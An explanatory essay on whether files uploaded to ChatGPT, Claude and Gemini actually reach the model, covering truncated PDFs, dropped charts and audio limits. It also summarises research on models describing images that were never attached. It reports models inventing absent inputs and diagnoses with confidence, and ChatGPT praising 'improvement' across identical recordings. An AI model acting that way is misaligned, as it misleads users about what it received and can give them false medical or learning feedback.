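Another participant had asked Copilot about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme, and judged one of the cited pages reliable because of its .org.uk address and its connection with Britain's National Health Service. When the interviewer asked what the page was about, the participant found that it explained how to talk to people in distress, and that "thyme" was part of a mnemonic. The participant still thought Copilot's claims were correct because they sounded logical, but began to wonder whether they were.

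Seymour and colleagues argue that citations can't make up for a model's errors if the model can get the citations wrong in the same way. In their transcripts, the bogus citations looked as plausible as the errors in the text. But participants said they would check anything with real consequences. Many would have used a web search, which might well return the same pages Copilot had used.

These findings probably carry over to uploads. Like a citation, a PDF's thumbnail suggests that the assistant has consulted a source, but it is harder to check. Readers can open a citation with one click and see what is on the page, but they have no comparable way to see which pages of an uploaded PDF reached the model. If people skip the one-click check, few are likely to search a long document to check an answer.

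### The missing experiment

None of these experiments compares the same model with and without an upload button. One easy test would be to repeat the 26-screenshot survey with a paperclip icon on half of the screenshots. This would show whether the icon changes what people expect, but not whether it changes what they do.

In a fuller version, letting only one group send a file would change what the model receives as well as what users see. The researchers could keep this from affecting the replies by writing them in advance and giving both groups the same ones. Everyone would have the same pension report open beside the chat window. One group would attach it with an upload button and see a thumbnail, while the other would have only a text box and ask about the report by name.

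Half of those answers should draw on the whole report, and the other half should be what a model might write if it had received only the typed question. Relying on an assistant more is reasonable when it has received the file, so the button misleads people to the extent that it makes them rely on answers written without it.

The researchers would need three measurements:

1. **Expectations.** Before any reply appears, participants rate how likely the assistant is to find a rule on page 2, find one on page 240, read a chart and summarize the risks. They also rate a task unrelated to the file, such as a long multiplication. If the button raises that rating too, people are taking it as a sign of general ability.
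2. **Reliance.** Participants answer paid questions about the fund, and the software records whether they open the report or just copy the assistant's answer. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues have already run two online experiments on over-reliance on wrong answers in AI search, so there are methods to borrow.
3. **Detected errors.** Participants mark anything they think is wrong or missing, including errors the researchers have planted, such as the 2023 deficit given as the current one. False alarms have to count as well, since someone who distrusts every sentence will catch every error.

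The experiment would need about 180 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, and many more to test whether the button's effect depends on the kind of answer. That is over ten times as many per group as in the mock-up experiment, but far fewer than Li and Aral recruited. The researchers should also ask which assistants participants have used and what those assistants could do, since expectations may carry over from one product to another.

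If both groups relied equally on the generic answer, the fluent text would be the main thing misleading users, and hiding the button would achieve little. Companies would do better to make sure the model tells users when it has no file. If the group with the button relied on the generic answer more and caught fewer of its errors, the button would be part of the problem, and a company could run the same test on a changed button.

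## Uploading a long or illustrated document

An upload button misleads people only if their file doesn't reach the model in the way they would expect. We can partly check this for documents, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish help pages about how their products handle uploaded files. The companies often change their rules for handling files, so a rule from June 2026 may no longer hold in December.

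An upload button implies that the model can read the whole document, which is mostly true of short text documents. In June 2026, ChatGPT Enterprise put an entire upload into the context window if it was under 110,000 tokens, or about 165 pages, which is enough for most letters, contracts and research papers. The implication is less reliable for longer documents and for those whose charts or pictures matter.

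### Two million tokens accepted

In June, OpenAI accepted text documents of up to 2 million tokens, or about 3,000 pages, and it still gave that limit on December 3. Under the June rules, ChatGPT Enterprise would have put the first 165 pages of such a document, or 5.5% of the text, in the context window and left the rest to retrieval.

OpenAI describes the retrieval step as a hybrid search. The model writes a search phrase based on the user's question, and the software then searches the index for passages that share the phrase's words or have a similar meaning.

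A question about early retirement already contains the words to search for, and one page may answer it. A request for the main risks to a pension fund is hard even for a search that matches by meaning. Such a search can find passages that never mention risk, but it ranks passages by how closely they resemble the request, not by how much they matter to the fund, so a routine page headed "Risk management" may well rank first. To judge which risks are the main ones, the model would need to see them all.

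The window also favors the beginning of a document. Annual reports tend to open with a chair's statement and highlights and put the detailed notes to the accounts at the back. A summary drawn mostly from the first 165 pages of a 300-page report will therefore emphasize what the trustees chose to put first, and readers can't tell this from the summary.

Comparisons are also hard, because the model needs passages from both documents and a single search may return several from one and none from the other. This could happen if someone asks which of two pension schemes has better early-retirement terms. OpenAI's o-series models could run two or three searches in turn, adjusting each to what they had already found. OpenAI recommended them for a question that covered early retirement, parental leave and overseas transfers together, but warned that they might struggle with questions that needed more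 than three searches. Comparing two long reports on ten points could easily take more than that.

OpenAI advised users to break documents of many hundreds of pages into parts, summarize each part and then ask for a "summary of summaries". This works only if the user uploads the parts separately. Half of the 300-page pension report is about 100,000 tokens, which fits. If she attaches both halves together, they total 200,000 tokens again, and the model directly receives no more of the report than before.

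To make answers easier to check, OpenAI also suggested telling the model to quote the exact text behind each answer, and to reply "No information found" if the answer isn't in the document. The quotations help readers check what an answer includes, but not what it leaves out. If the search misses the warning about the employer on page 240, "No information found" is accurate for the text the model received, but the user will take it to mean that the report contains no such warning.

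### Three files at once

When several documents together exceeded 110,000 tokens, ChatGPT Enterprise divided the space in two steps, according to OpenAI:

1. It split the first 55,000 tokens evenly among the documents.
2. It split the other 55,000 among the documents that had not fitted in full, in proportion to how much text each had left.

Suppose a trustee uploads a 30-page members' guide (20,000 tokens), a 90-page valuation of the fund (60,000) and a 180-page investment report (120,000). The first step divides 55,000 tokens equally, so each document gets 18,333. That leaves 145,000 tokens of text, and the second 55,000 is divided in proportion to how much each document has left. The investment report has 101,667 tokens left, or 70% of the total, so it gets 70% of the second 55,000.

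| Document | Length in tokens | First step | Second step | Total in the window | Share of the document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members' guide | 20,000 | 18,333 | 632 | about 19,000 | 95% |
| Valuation | 60,000 | 18,333 | 15,805 | about 34,100 | 57% |
| Investment report | 120,000 | 18,333 | 38,563 | about 56,900 | 47% |

Short documents benefit from this, but even the guide loses its last page and a half, although the model's context window could have held five copies of it.

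The valuation lost more, about 39 pages, when the investment report was added. Without that third file, the guide and the valuation would have come to 80,000 tokens and fitted in the window in full. If the actuaries recommended a contribution rate on page 70 of the valuation, the model would have received that page before the trustee added the investment report, but afterwards only if a search found it. The trustee would have seen only a third thumbnail. OpenAI did tell customers that fewer, more focused documents generally gave more accurate answers, though most people probably assume that extra material can only help. A reader would also have to work through the arithmetic to see how much text a third file could push out.

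Even users who know the rule may not know when it applies. In *Knowledge file upload limitations*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, one user quoted the rule and wanted to keep documents small enough to avoid the search index, so that ChatGPT would process them fully. The documents were for a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that someone has given its own instructions and reference files. Another user guessed that the limits were the same on every plan, but had found no other documentation and suggested asking OpenAI's support team.

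### Whether the June rule still holds

The 110,000-token rule may be out of date. OpenAI warned that the details could change without notice, and one already looked outdated. The guide to file uploads gave 128,000 tokens as the maximum context window in ChatGPT Enterprise, but in the same month OpenAI listed a 196,000-token window for GPT-5.5 Thinking, which Enterprise customers could choose.

The models have since changed, and GPT-6 began rolling out in Enterprise chats on October 7, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*. As of November 19, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits* gives no context window for it. On November 13, OpenAI's index of help pages, *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu*, still listed the guide to file uploads, but with a different description from a month earlier. OpenAI's general help page on uploads doesn't state how much of a document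 goes into the context window.

A customer who relied on the June percentages in December would therefore be taking a risk. The underlying problem has probably persisted, though, because some files will depend on search as long as the upload limit is larger than the context window.

### Charts and pictures in ChatGPT

A document can fit in the context window and still reach the model without its charts. In June 2026, ChatGPT gave the model the pictures in a document only if the document was a PDF and the user had an Enterprise account. OpenAI's *Visual Retrieval with PDFs FAQ* told Enterprise customers to click the paperclip icon, upload a PDF and ask about its text or charts. *Working with files in ChatGPT*, a general introduction from OpenAI, also directs users to a paperclip. Two people could therefore click the same icon and upload the same PDF, but only the one with an Enterprise account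 would get answers based on its charts.

The app caused this failure, since the models themselves could read charts. As of May, according to OpenAI's *File inputs*, models from GPT-4o onwards received page images when software developers sent them a PDF directly. Most ChatGPT users had access to such models, but the app removed the charts before the model received the document.

Even for Enterprise customers, the model did not always receive charts intact. The software shrank images to save space, and OpenAI estimated that about 350 pages of mixed text and images would fill the 110,000 tokens. In longer PDFs, the software linked each image to the surrounding text in the search index, so the model received a chart from the later pages only if a search found it. A chart with an uninformative caption might be hard to find.

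When the software discards a chart, the model may still receive some of its text. Many charts in digital PDFs store their labels as ordinary text, so text extraction can keep the years along the axis and a few percentages but lose the line that connects them. If the caption mentions the fund's "improving position", the model has enough to describe a steady rise, which might be right or might miss a sharp fall in 2022. A user who gets back some of the chart's real numbers has good reason to think that the model has seen the chart.

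OpenAI's suggestions for using the feature did not always fit these limits. On its June page about file uploads, OpenAI suggested uploading a PowerPoint presentation to get feedback on its content, but stated further down that ChatGPT discarded any images in such files. For a presentation made up mostly of charts, the feedback would have been about titles and bullet points. OpenAI advised Enterprise customers to convert such files to PDF first.

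The documented rule for PDFs changed in the autumn. OpenAI still listed the FAQ about Enterprise PDFs on October 12 but had dropped it from the index by November 13. By late November, ChatGPT could analyze charts in PDFs according to OpenAI's general help page, which didn't limit this to Enterprise. The product may have changed before the documentation did.

According to OpenAI, the exception for PDFs saved among a project's files still applied on December 3. A ChatGPT project is a collection of chats that share a set of reference files. The exception also covers files saved as knowledge in a custom GPT, though OpenAI plans to retire custom GPTs for many Enterprise customers on December 11. As a result, someone who saves a report once for use in every chat may get less of it than someone who attaches it to each chat separately.

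For other file types, OpenAI currently tells users to upload images separately if ChatGPT doesn't support embedded images in their file, but it doesn't list the unsupported types. Someone with a Word document full of diagrams has to test whether ChatGPT can see them, and the example of the chart labels suggests that a plausible answer wouldn't prove that it can.

### Claude's 100-page threshold

In the Claude app, whether the model receives a PDF's charts depends on the number of pages. As of November 14, 2026, according to Anthropic's *Upload files to Claude*, Claude analyzed both text and visual elements in PDFs of up to 100 pages, but only text in PDFs of 101 to 1,000 pages. The app rejected longer PDFs with the error "Uploaded file is too large".

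The threshold applies to the whole file, so if someone adds a one-page cover letter to a 100-page report, the model receives none of the report's charts. The 300-page pension report would also arrive without charts. Splitting it into three 100-page PDFs should restore them, since Claude accepts up to 20 files in a chat, provided that everything fits in the context window. Anthropic suggests dividing large documents, but only to stay within its limits, so a user whose 300-page upload succeeded has no obvious reason to follow the advice.

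Long scanned documents with no text layer are the worst case, unless the app first runs text-recognition software on them. Anthropic doesn't mention such a step on its help page.

On May 22, Anthropic told users that Claude could analyze text and visuals in PDFs of under 100 pages, and would process only the text of PDFs "over 1000 pages". It gave no rule for lengths in between. The 1,000 may have been a mistake for 100, or the product may have worked differently then. Either way, a customer with a 300-page report could not have learned from this guidance whether Claude would see its charts.

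According to both versions of the page, Claude gets the text of Word documents and other non-PDF files but can't read any images embedded in them.

The limits for software developers are higher. As of November 8, Anthropic's *PDF support* listed a limit of 600 pages per request for models with a context window of 1 million tokens, and 100 pages for models with a smaller window. Anthropic doesn't explain why the app stops sending images after 100 pages, but cost is a plausible reason. The company estimates that the text of a page typically takes 1,500 to 3,000 tokens, and the page's image adds more. At those rates, the text of 300 dense pages would take 450,000 to 900,000 tokens.

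### Gemini's warning about large files

In Google's Gemini app, the size of the context window depends on the user's plan. As of May 26, 2026, it was 32,000 tokens for people without a subscription, 128,000 for AI Plus subscribers, and 1 million for Pro and Ultra subscribers. In February 2025, Google described 32,000 tokens as around 50 pages of text, as reported in 9to5Google's *Free Gemini users can now upload, analyze documents*.

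At 200,000 tokens, the pension report is more than six times as long as the free window and about one and a half times as long as the Plus window, but it fills only a fifth of the largest. The upload limits don't reflect these differences. As of August 24, Google's *Upload & analyze files in Gemini Apps* listed a limit of 100 MB per document and ten files per prompt. It listed longer limits on paid plans for audio and video, but not for documents. A free user can therefore attach the same report as a Pro subscriber, although the free model can take in only about a sixth of it at once.

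If a file is too large, Google's Gemini app may display the warning "Your uploads may be too large for the best results". Google explains that Gemini may then miss connections or details, especially if the prompt depends on many details scattered through large files. This is a fair description of how summaries go wrong.

A user who sees the message knows to be careful with the answer but doesn't know which pages to check. Google suggests uploading smaller files or upgrading to a plan with a larger window, but doesn't explain whether the app searches the excess text, as ChatGPT Enterprise did, or drops it.

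Google's rules on charts are clearer for developers than for users of the app. In *Document understanding*, as of June 26, Google told developers that Gemini models could read PDFs visually up to 1,000 pages or 50 MB. From other formats, the models received only plain text, without charts or formatting. Google counted each PDF page as 258 tokens, so 300 pages would take 77,400 tokens, more than twice the free app's context window. The app may process pages differently, and its help page has no rule for charts like Anthropic's.

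### What the user sees

Users should notice a limit that stops an upload. ChatGPT displays an error when a user's storage is full, and Claude displays one when a document exceeds 1,000 pages. Gemini also warns users when an upload works but the answer may suffer. Users may not notice other limits, because the companies' help pages mention no such message for them. Examples include when ChatGPT makes the end of a report available only through search, when a third file displaces part of the second, and when Claude drops the charts from a 101-page PDF.

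Users could look up these rules, but they would first have to suspect that the rules existed. In June, an Enterprise customer would also have had to find the right page, because the general FAQ covered the 2-million-token limit, while a separate Enterprise guide covered the 110,000 tokens and the allocation rule. If a notice beside the thumbnail showed which parts had reached the model, people wouldn't need to search for this information.

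The help pages describe how the companies intended their products to handle files, so they can't show how often people get a wrong answer as a result. Many questions don't depend on the missing parts. For example, someone who asks when a pension scheme was founded will probably get the right date even if the model hasn't seen the charts.

When a question depends on a chart in a PDF, users can check whether the model can read the chart by asking for a value that isn't printed in its labels or the surrounding text, such as the height of an unlabelled bar. They can then start a new chat, attach a screenshot of the chart and ask again. If only the second answer is close, the model probably didn't receive the chart from the PDF, or received it at too low a resolution to read. Unlike a request for a sentence from page 240, this question can't be answered by text search alone, though the model could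 still guess correctly.

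## Uploading a recording and talking to the model

A recording can lose more information than a PDF before it reaches the model. Software may turn the speech into text and discard the speaker's accent and tone of voice, and some models can't take in sound at all. But ChatGPT users attach a recording the same way they attach a report, by clicking the plus sign and choosing "Add photos & files".

OpenAI launched audio uploads on October 6, 2026. According to its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), paying customers could upload a recording of a meeting, interview or lecture and turn it into structured notes or a follow-up email.

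By late November, the documented limits were much tighter than those examples suggest. OpenAI told users to select GPT-6 in the Chat tab and set it to Instant, which could transcribe recordings of up to six minutes on eligible paid plans. That is long enough for a voice memo but not for most lectures. The file-size limit was 512 MB, enough for almost nine hours of sound in an MP3 of ordinary quality (128 kilobits per second). ChatGPT might process a recording longer than six minutes in sections if its data-analysis tool was available, but OpenAI promised only "best-effort" processing and warned that very long recordings might time out.

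GPT-6.2, the newer model, can't transcribe or understand recordings uploaded in Chat. Levytam (2026) reported in *OpenAI Brings GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT's Main Chat Tab* that it arrived there around November 24 with better image understanding, instruction following and web research. A subscriber who switched to it for help with pictures would therefore have lost the ability to ask about recordings, which few people would expect from a newer version. Transcription was also unavailable in Work, ChatGPT's mode for longer tasks, and in Codex, its coding agent, though users might still be able to attach and preview a recording in either.

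Here the product accepts a file without delivering it to the model. OpenAI doesn't explain what ChatGPT will reply if someone then asks for a summary, but as with the pension report, a model could write something plausible from the typed request alone. If a recording "uploads but won't transcribe", OpenAI's first advice is to check whether the selected model supports audio, so the company evidently expects some people to discover the limit when transcription fails.

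### Two interviews

The French technology site Clubic tested audio uploads on two real interviews and published the results the day after the launch. Legouge (2026), in *ChatGPT accepte enfin les fichiers audio*, found the transcripts pleasant to read and very good on speakers and proper names. Legouge had trouble with long recordings: one file was too long, audio was split into parts, and a transcript was incomplete. Legouge advised readers to check the processing step by step.

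Two interviews are too few to estimate how often transcription fails, and OpenAI may have changed the feature since. Still, a missing answer can be harder to notice than a garbled name, because the sentences around the gap may still read smoothly. A user can catch a transcript that stops early by comparing its last words with the end of the recording. They would have to check the places where the software divided the file to catch a gap in the middle.

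### One clip, five scores

In September, before OpenAI announced audio uploads, Olle Linge's *No, ChatGPT can't analyse your Mandarin pronunciation* (2026) described how Linge, a Mandarin teacher, uploaded a recording of the sentence *máfan nǐ bǎ yán dì gěi wǒ* ("Please pass me the salt") to ChatGPT. Linge asked ChatGPT to suggest improvements and rate the pronunciation from 1 to 10, with 10 meaning native-like, then uploaded audio four more times and asked for follow-up feedback.

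| Upload | Score | ChatGPT's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | Inaccurate tones in *máfan* and *gěi wǒ*, and a slightly careful rhythm |
| 2 | 7 | Sounds the same, with no improvement |
| 3 | 8 | Clear improvement in *máfan* and fluency |
| 4 | 8.5 | *Gěi wǒ* is better, but rhythm and intonation need work |
| 5 | 9 | Rhythm and linking noticeably more native-like |

All five uploads were the same recording of a native-speaking teacher from Beijing. Linge considers 10 the only reasonable score.

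ChatGPT reported an improvement even though the recording never changed. Linge thinks the conversation caused this, since a request for corrections prompts the model to find errors, and a series of uploads suggests a student who is practising. That is plausible, but chance may also have contributed. When Linge gave ChatGPT the same clip and prompt in separate chats, with memory off, the scores ranged from 6.5 to 8.5, a spread as wide as the rise from 7 to 9. Either way, the scores were useless for measuring this speaker's pronunciation.

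ChatGPT also got the target pronunciation wrong. It gave both syllables of *máfan* a rising tone, but the second is normally neutral. The character for that syllable has a rising tone on its own, so a model could make this mistake from the written sentence alone.

None of this shows whether the model received any sound. It might have received the audio and been unable to judge it, or it might have had only a transcript. Some of the feedback could even have been based on the filename. The filename of the copy on Linge's website gives the sentence in Roman letters with tone numbers, so if Linge uploaded the clip under that name, the model could have picked out the difficult syllables without hearing them. ChatGPT's status messages may mention pitch analysis, but Linge points out that this doesn't prove the score depended on it.

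Linge used GPT-5.6 at its highest thinking setting, so the result may not hold for GPT-6. The test would be easy to repeat. Ideally, a new version would include some bad recordings, because a model that gave every recording a 10 would pass Linge's. A useful pronunciation coach should score the teacher's clip highly in every new chat and give lower scores to copies with known mistakes. Learners would have trouble checking this themselves, since many ask for feedback because they can't hear their own errors.

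### Words and sounds

A good transcript is enough to summarize what people decided at a meeting, but not to judge a singer's pitch or a speaker's mood. A transcript of a song contains only the lyrics, and "That's fine" reads the same whether the speaker was cheerful or furious.

Transcription is also a poor indirect test of pronunciation. Speech-recognition software favors likely words, so it may silently correct a learner's mistake. It can also be too harsh: according to Hacking Chinese's *Using speech recognition to improve Chinese pronunciation part 2*, learners can use it to check whether their single-syllable words are near-native, but it misinterprets other learners' speech more than a human listener would.

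A language teacher's blog post, *Trying Language Coach Prompt with different LLMs* (March 2026), shows how differently assistants can treat a recording. Microsoft's Copilot rejected the file type. Perplexity, an AI search assistant, accepted the recording and gave feedback on everything except pronunciation, as one would expect if it had only a transcript. Google's Gemini was the only assistant the blogger found that could listen to the sounds. Linge's experience is a reason to try the same clip twice before relying on that finding, since ChatGPT also commented on sounds in great detail.

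OpenAI has built voice conversations in three ways, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes:

- **A chain of models.** The original ChatGPT Voice used one model to transcribe the user's speech, a second to write a reply and a third to read it aloud. Information could get lost between them.
- **One audio model that takes turns.** Advanced Voice processed and generated sound in a single model, but waited for the user to stop speaking.
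- **Continuous listening.** GPT-Live, which OpenAI launched in July 2026, processes incoming sound while it speaks.

GPT-Live-1.1 and its smaller version, Quip, are therefore current models that process sound directly. OpenAI says GPT-6 at Instant transcribes uploads, but doesn't explain whether the model processes the sound itself or text from a separate transcription tool.

A model can receive sound and still be bad at judging it. Linge also recommends recording the word "water" once, asking ChatGPT which of seven accents it has, and then playing it over and over. With recorded messages, ChatGPT went through the accents in an arbitrary order and invented a plausible explanation for each. GPT-Live no longer did this and answered more consistently, but it still got the accent wrong.

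Other features might encourage learners to expect more. The September edition of OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) describes a pronunciation aid that lets users tap a word to hear it aloud and see a phonetic breakdown. OpenAI also lists practicing languages among the uses of Voice and dictation. A learner who hears ChatGPT pronounce a word well could easily assume that it can tell when they pronounce it badly, though OpenAI doesn't promise in either case to grade anyone's accent.

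### The model behind the voice button

Until July 2026, people who talked to ChatGPT got a weaker model than people who typed. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s voice mode just got a major upgrade* pointed out the difference in November 2025, after OpenAI put voice and text in the same chat window. In April, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that voice mode ran on a "much older, much weaker model", and that this was not obvious to many people because "the AI that you can talk to should be the smartest AI".

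Part of Willison's evidence was that voice mode gave April 2024 as its knowledge cutoff. This was not conclusive on its own, because models can be wrong about themselves. He also quoted Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who contrasted Advanced Voice Mode fumbling "the dumbest questions" with OpenAI's top paid coding model restructuring a whole code base. OpenAI's own tests later confirmed that Advanced Voice had plenty of room for improvement, as GPT-Live-1 substantially outperformed it on GPQA, a test of expert-level science questions, and made strong gains on a test of finding obscure information on the web.

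GPT-Live handles the conversation, but can pass a question to a stronger model when it needs a search or more reasoning, and keep talking in the meantime. At launch the stronger model was GPT-5.5. Since September 9, OpenAI has let users choose among the models available on their plan, including GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, with the same controls as in text chat. Someone who chooses Astra is still talking to GPT-Live, which consults Astra on some questions, though they may reasonably think they are talking to Astra. If GPT-Live treats a hard question as easy, the user may get GPT-Live's own weaker answer.

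Users can learn little about the underlying models from the option names in the voice settings (Live, Advanced and Standard), but OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Voice* has more information. As of mid-November, Free users and subscribers to Go, a cheaper paid plan, spoke to the smaller model, Quip, while Plus and Pro subscribers got the full GPT-Live-1.1. Go subscribers had received the full version in July, but OpenAI moved them to the smaller one in September.

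In October, OpenAI began a French advertising campaign in which two grandmothers chat aloud with ChatGPT and interrupt it. *OpenAI mise sur deux grands-mères pour faire connaître ChatGPT Voix en France* (Loupia, 2026) noted that the demonstration hides some differences between subscriptions.

ChatGPT's message box also has a microphone button for dictation, which turns speech into text that the user can edit before sending. *Vous dictez dans ChatGPT ?* (Aubard, 2026) reports that since November 18 the words can appear while the user is still speaking, and the ten-minute limit is gone. Dictation is probably the better choice for a hard question, since the question goes straight to the model selected for text. Users can also see exactly which words that model will receive. By contrast, OpenAI warns that the transcript of a Voice conversation may not match what either side said.

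### Speed and staged releases

OpenAI has a good reason to use a separate model for conversation. People notice even short silences when they talk, so a model that reasoned at length before every reply would be tiresome to speak to. Passing only the harder questions to a slower model is a sensible compromise, and OpenAI can replace the slower model without rebuilding the voice model.

Releasing features in stages also gets them to people sooner. Before audio uploads existed, Poca1, a user of OpenAI's forum, asked in *New ChatGPT .mp3 and .mp4 file support* for a way to transcribe lectures, meetings and voice notes. Delaying the feature until every model could handle sound would have helped nobody. OpenAI describes transcription in Work and Codex as "not currently available", so it may be added later. OpenAI has added missing features before, such as plugins, which came to GPT-Live in September,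 about eleven weeks after its launch.

Criticism of these products can also go out of date quickly. Three months after complaining about the old voice model, Willison called its replacement "very impressive" in *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) and reported talking to it for an hour on a dog walk. Anyone still avoiding voice because of the April post would be underestimating the new model.

But new versions can also lack abilities that older ones had. OpenAI plans to retire Advanced and Standard on December 11 and move their remaining users to Live automatically. As of mid-November, only Advanced offered video and screen sharing, so people who rely on either will lose it unless OpenAI adds it to Live in time. GPT-6.2 can't transcribe the recordings that GPT-6 can. Releasing features in stages may justify both gaps for a while, but OpenAI could still stop people from attaching recordings to a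 model that can't use them.

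## Answers about images the model never received

When a recording or picture fails to reach the model, the model still receives the user's question and may answer from that alone. Researchers have tested this much more thoroughly with pictures than with sound. They ask about an image without attaching one and record whether the model points out that the image is missing or describes one anyway.

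Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, ran this test on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. When they asked for the license plate number in a photo that did not exist, Google's Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas plate, BYR 3342. They call such an answer a *mirage*, meaning the model describes a nonexistent image without expressing doubt or saying that it is supposing. They distinguish this from ordinary hallucination, where a model adds false details to a real task, such as an invented citation in an essay. In a mirage, the model invents the input itself. Its answer can still be right, so checking the answer doesn't always reveal the problem.

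### Two hundred questions without pictures

Asadi and colleagues' test set, Phantom-0, has 200 questions, ten in each of 20 categories. The categories cover medicine, biology, everyday scenes, science, technical drawings, geography, art and reading text in images. Some questions are about chest X-rays, handwritten notes, birds, circuit diagrams or the size of a crowd.

The models included GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The researchers sent only the questions, using the companies' APIs, which let developers' software send requests to a model. They added "Answer based on the image" to a few questions that could have passed for general knowledge, such as what phase the moon is in.

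On average across the categories, the models confidently described a nonexistent image more than 60% of the time. Newer versions of a model sometimes did so more often than older ones.

GPT-5 checked whether each answer mentioned a missing image or showed any uncertainty, and any answer that did neither counted as a mirage. This rule would miss an invented X-ray if the answer hedged, and it would also count a general explanation that described no particular image. The 60% is therefore a rough figure, although the published examples leave little doubt that models often invent images in detail.

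Different models often invented different answers. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, each with textbook details. Gemini 3 Pro identified a newspaper's language as Spanish at one reasoning setting and Chinese at another, and both times it quoted text supposedly from the page. Someone who saw both answers would know something was wrong, but most people see only one because they ask one assistant once.

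### What the software tells the model

The rates depended heavily on what else the researchers sent with the question. In a second run, they told the models to base their statements on "the visual evidence in the data", an instruction developers commonly use because it improves answers about real images. Most models then described nonexistent images 90% to 100% of the time. The instruction apparently led them to assume there was an image.

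People who use the companies' own apps may see fewer mirages. Asadi and colleagues noticed that the models acknowledged missing images more often in the apps than through the APIs, and they suspect that the companies have added safeguards. But when they put "Number of attachments: 1" before the question, the apps produced mirages about as often as the APIs did. They describe the comparison only in general terms, so it doesn't show how often an ordinary ChatGPT user would get a mirage.

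WildChat's chatbot had no information about the page it ran on. Here the model received information about an attachment, and the information was false.

### Invented diagnoses

To see what models invent in medical cases, Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe an image and give a final diagnosis. They asked 200 times each about a skin mole, an electrocardiogram (a recording of the heart's electrical activity), a brain scan, a chest X-ray and a tissue slide.

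"Normal" was among the most common answers, as were replies that gave no diagnosis. But diseases were more common in total, and they included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. A patient whose photo of a mole failed to upload could therefore get a frightening diagnosis that isn't based on any image.

This would probably happen less often outside the test. Every prompt falsely stated that one image was attached, and asking for a "final diagnosis" encourages the model to name a disease. The researchers also tested only one model this way, so the bias towards disease may be weaker in others. In one Phantom-0 example, GPT-5 reported that a nonexistent chest X-ray showed no acute abnormality. That could be just as dangerous, because a patient with pneumonia might decide not to see a doctor.

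### High scores without images

Companies often report a model's score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, as evidence that it understands images. Asadi and colleagues gave four models the questions from six such benchmarks, with and without the images or video frames. They divided each model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them and called the result its *mirage score*. If a model got 80% right with images and 60% without, its mirage score would be 75%.

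The models' average scores were between 70% and 80%. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical ones towards the top.

A mirage score makes no allowance for lucky guesses, so these percentages may overstate how little the images mattered. One of the medical benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of 430 yes-or-no questions about radiology images. Flipping a coin would get about half of them right, for a mirage score of 67% against a model with 75% accuracy.

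The researchers also write that in every case, models' accuracy without images exceeded the accuracy that images added. Their counts elsewhere in the paper don't quite support this. Without images, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 335 of the 1,042 questions (32%) in MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark. With images it got 68.8%, so the images added about 37 points. The two sets of figures may come from different runs.

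Even so, the models did far better than chance on questions that are supposed to require an image. MMMU-Pro is a benchmark of college-level questions, with a filtering step meant to exclude those a text-only model could solve. Without the images, GPT-5.1 and the two Gemini models still got between 45% and 50% of the benchmark's questions right.

A model can answer some questions about missing images from ordinary knowledge, since a question may describe a patient's age and symptoms in enough detail to suggest the diagnosis. Models may also have seen some of the questions in training. Gemini 3 Pro did better on two medical benchmarks when the prompt included the benchmark's name, which suggests that it had learned patterns specific to those benchmarks.

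Asadi and colleagues showed how well a model with no vision can do using such patterns. They started with a small text-only version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, released about nine months before ReXVQA, a large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. They trained it on 100,000 of the set's questions and answers, without the X-rays. On questions kept back for testing, it outscored all the leading models that can take images and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones.

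The result shows that the wording of the questions and answer options reveals a lot about the correct answers, so a company could top this benchmark with a product that can't process images. It doesn't show that the small model can diagnose anyone. The model had been trained on 100,000 questions of the same kind, and the radiologists presumably had no such practice.

### Telling the model to guess

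To find questions that don't need an image, researchers often tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with leaving the image out without saying so. They gave GPT-5.1 the questions from three benchmarks both ways. In the guessing condition, they told the model that "the image has been removed" and asked for its best guess with a reason.

GPT-5.1 did worse on all three benchmarks when it was told that it was guessing. Across MMMU-Pro's 30 subjects, it did worse with this warning in 23, better in five and equally well in two. The same information was missing in both conditions, so the difference must come from how the model responded to the warning.

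Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model told to guess answers more conservatively, using only the obvious clues in the question. In their account, a model that responds as if an image were present describes a likely one, and may draw on associations it would not otherwise use. This is plausible, since an examiner who asks about an X-ray usually has a fairly typical one in mind, and describing a typical X-ray could lead the model to the right answer. But they tested this on one model and didn't examine its internal workings. The added instruction may also have hurt performance by conflicting with the rest of the prompt, which told the model to answer from the image provided.

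Either way, asking models to guess is a poor way to find questions that don't need an image, because it misses some of them. The results also show that a true statement about what the model has received can change its answer, just as the false attachment count did.

### Which questions need the image

B-Clean, the researchers' method for repairing a benchmark, does not tell models to guess. The researchers first give the questions, without images, to every model they want to compare. They remove each question that at least one model got right, then test the models with images on the remaining questions. When they applied B-Clean to three benchmarks, it removed about three quarters of the questions from each.

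| Benchmark | Questions before and after | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (college subjects) | 1,730 → 428 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 81.0% → 72.8% | 68.0% → 68.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 2,000 → 514 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% | 65.9% → 39.1% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 1,042 → 240 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 68.8% → 23.2% | 63.5% → 22.1% |

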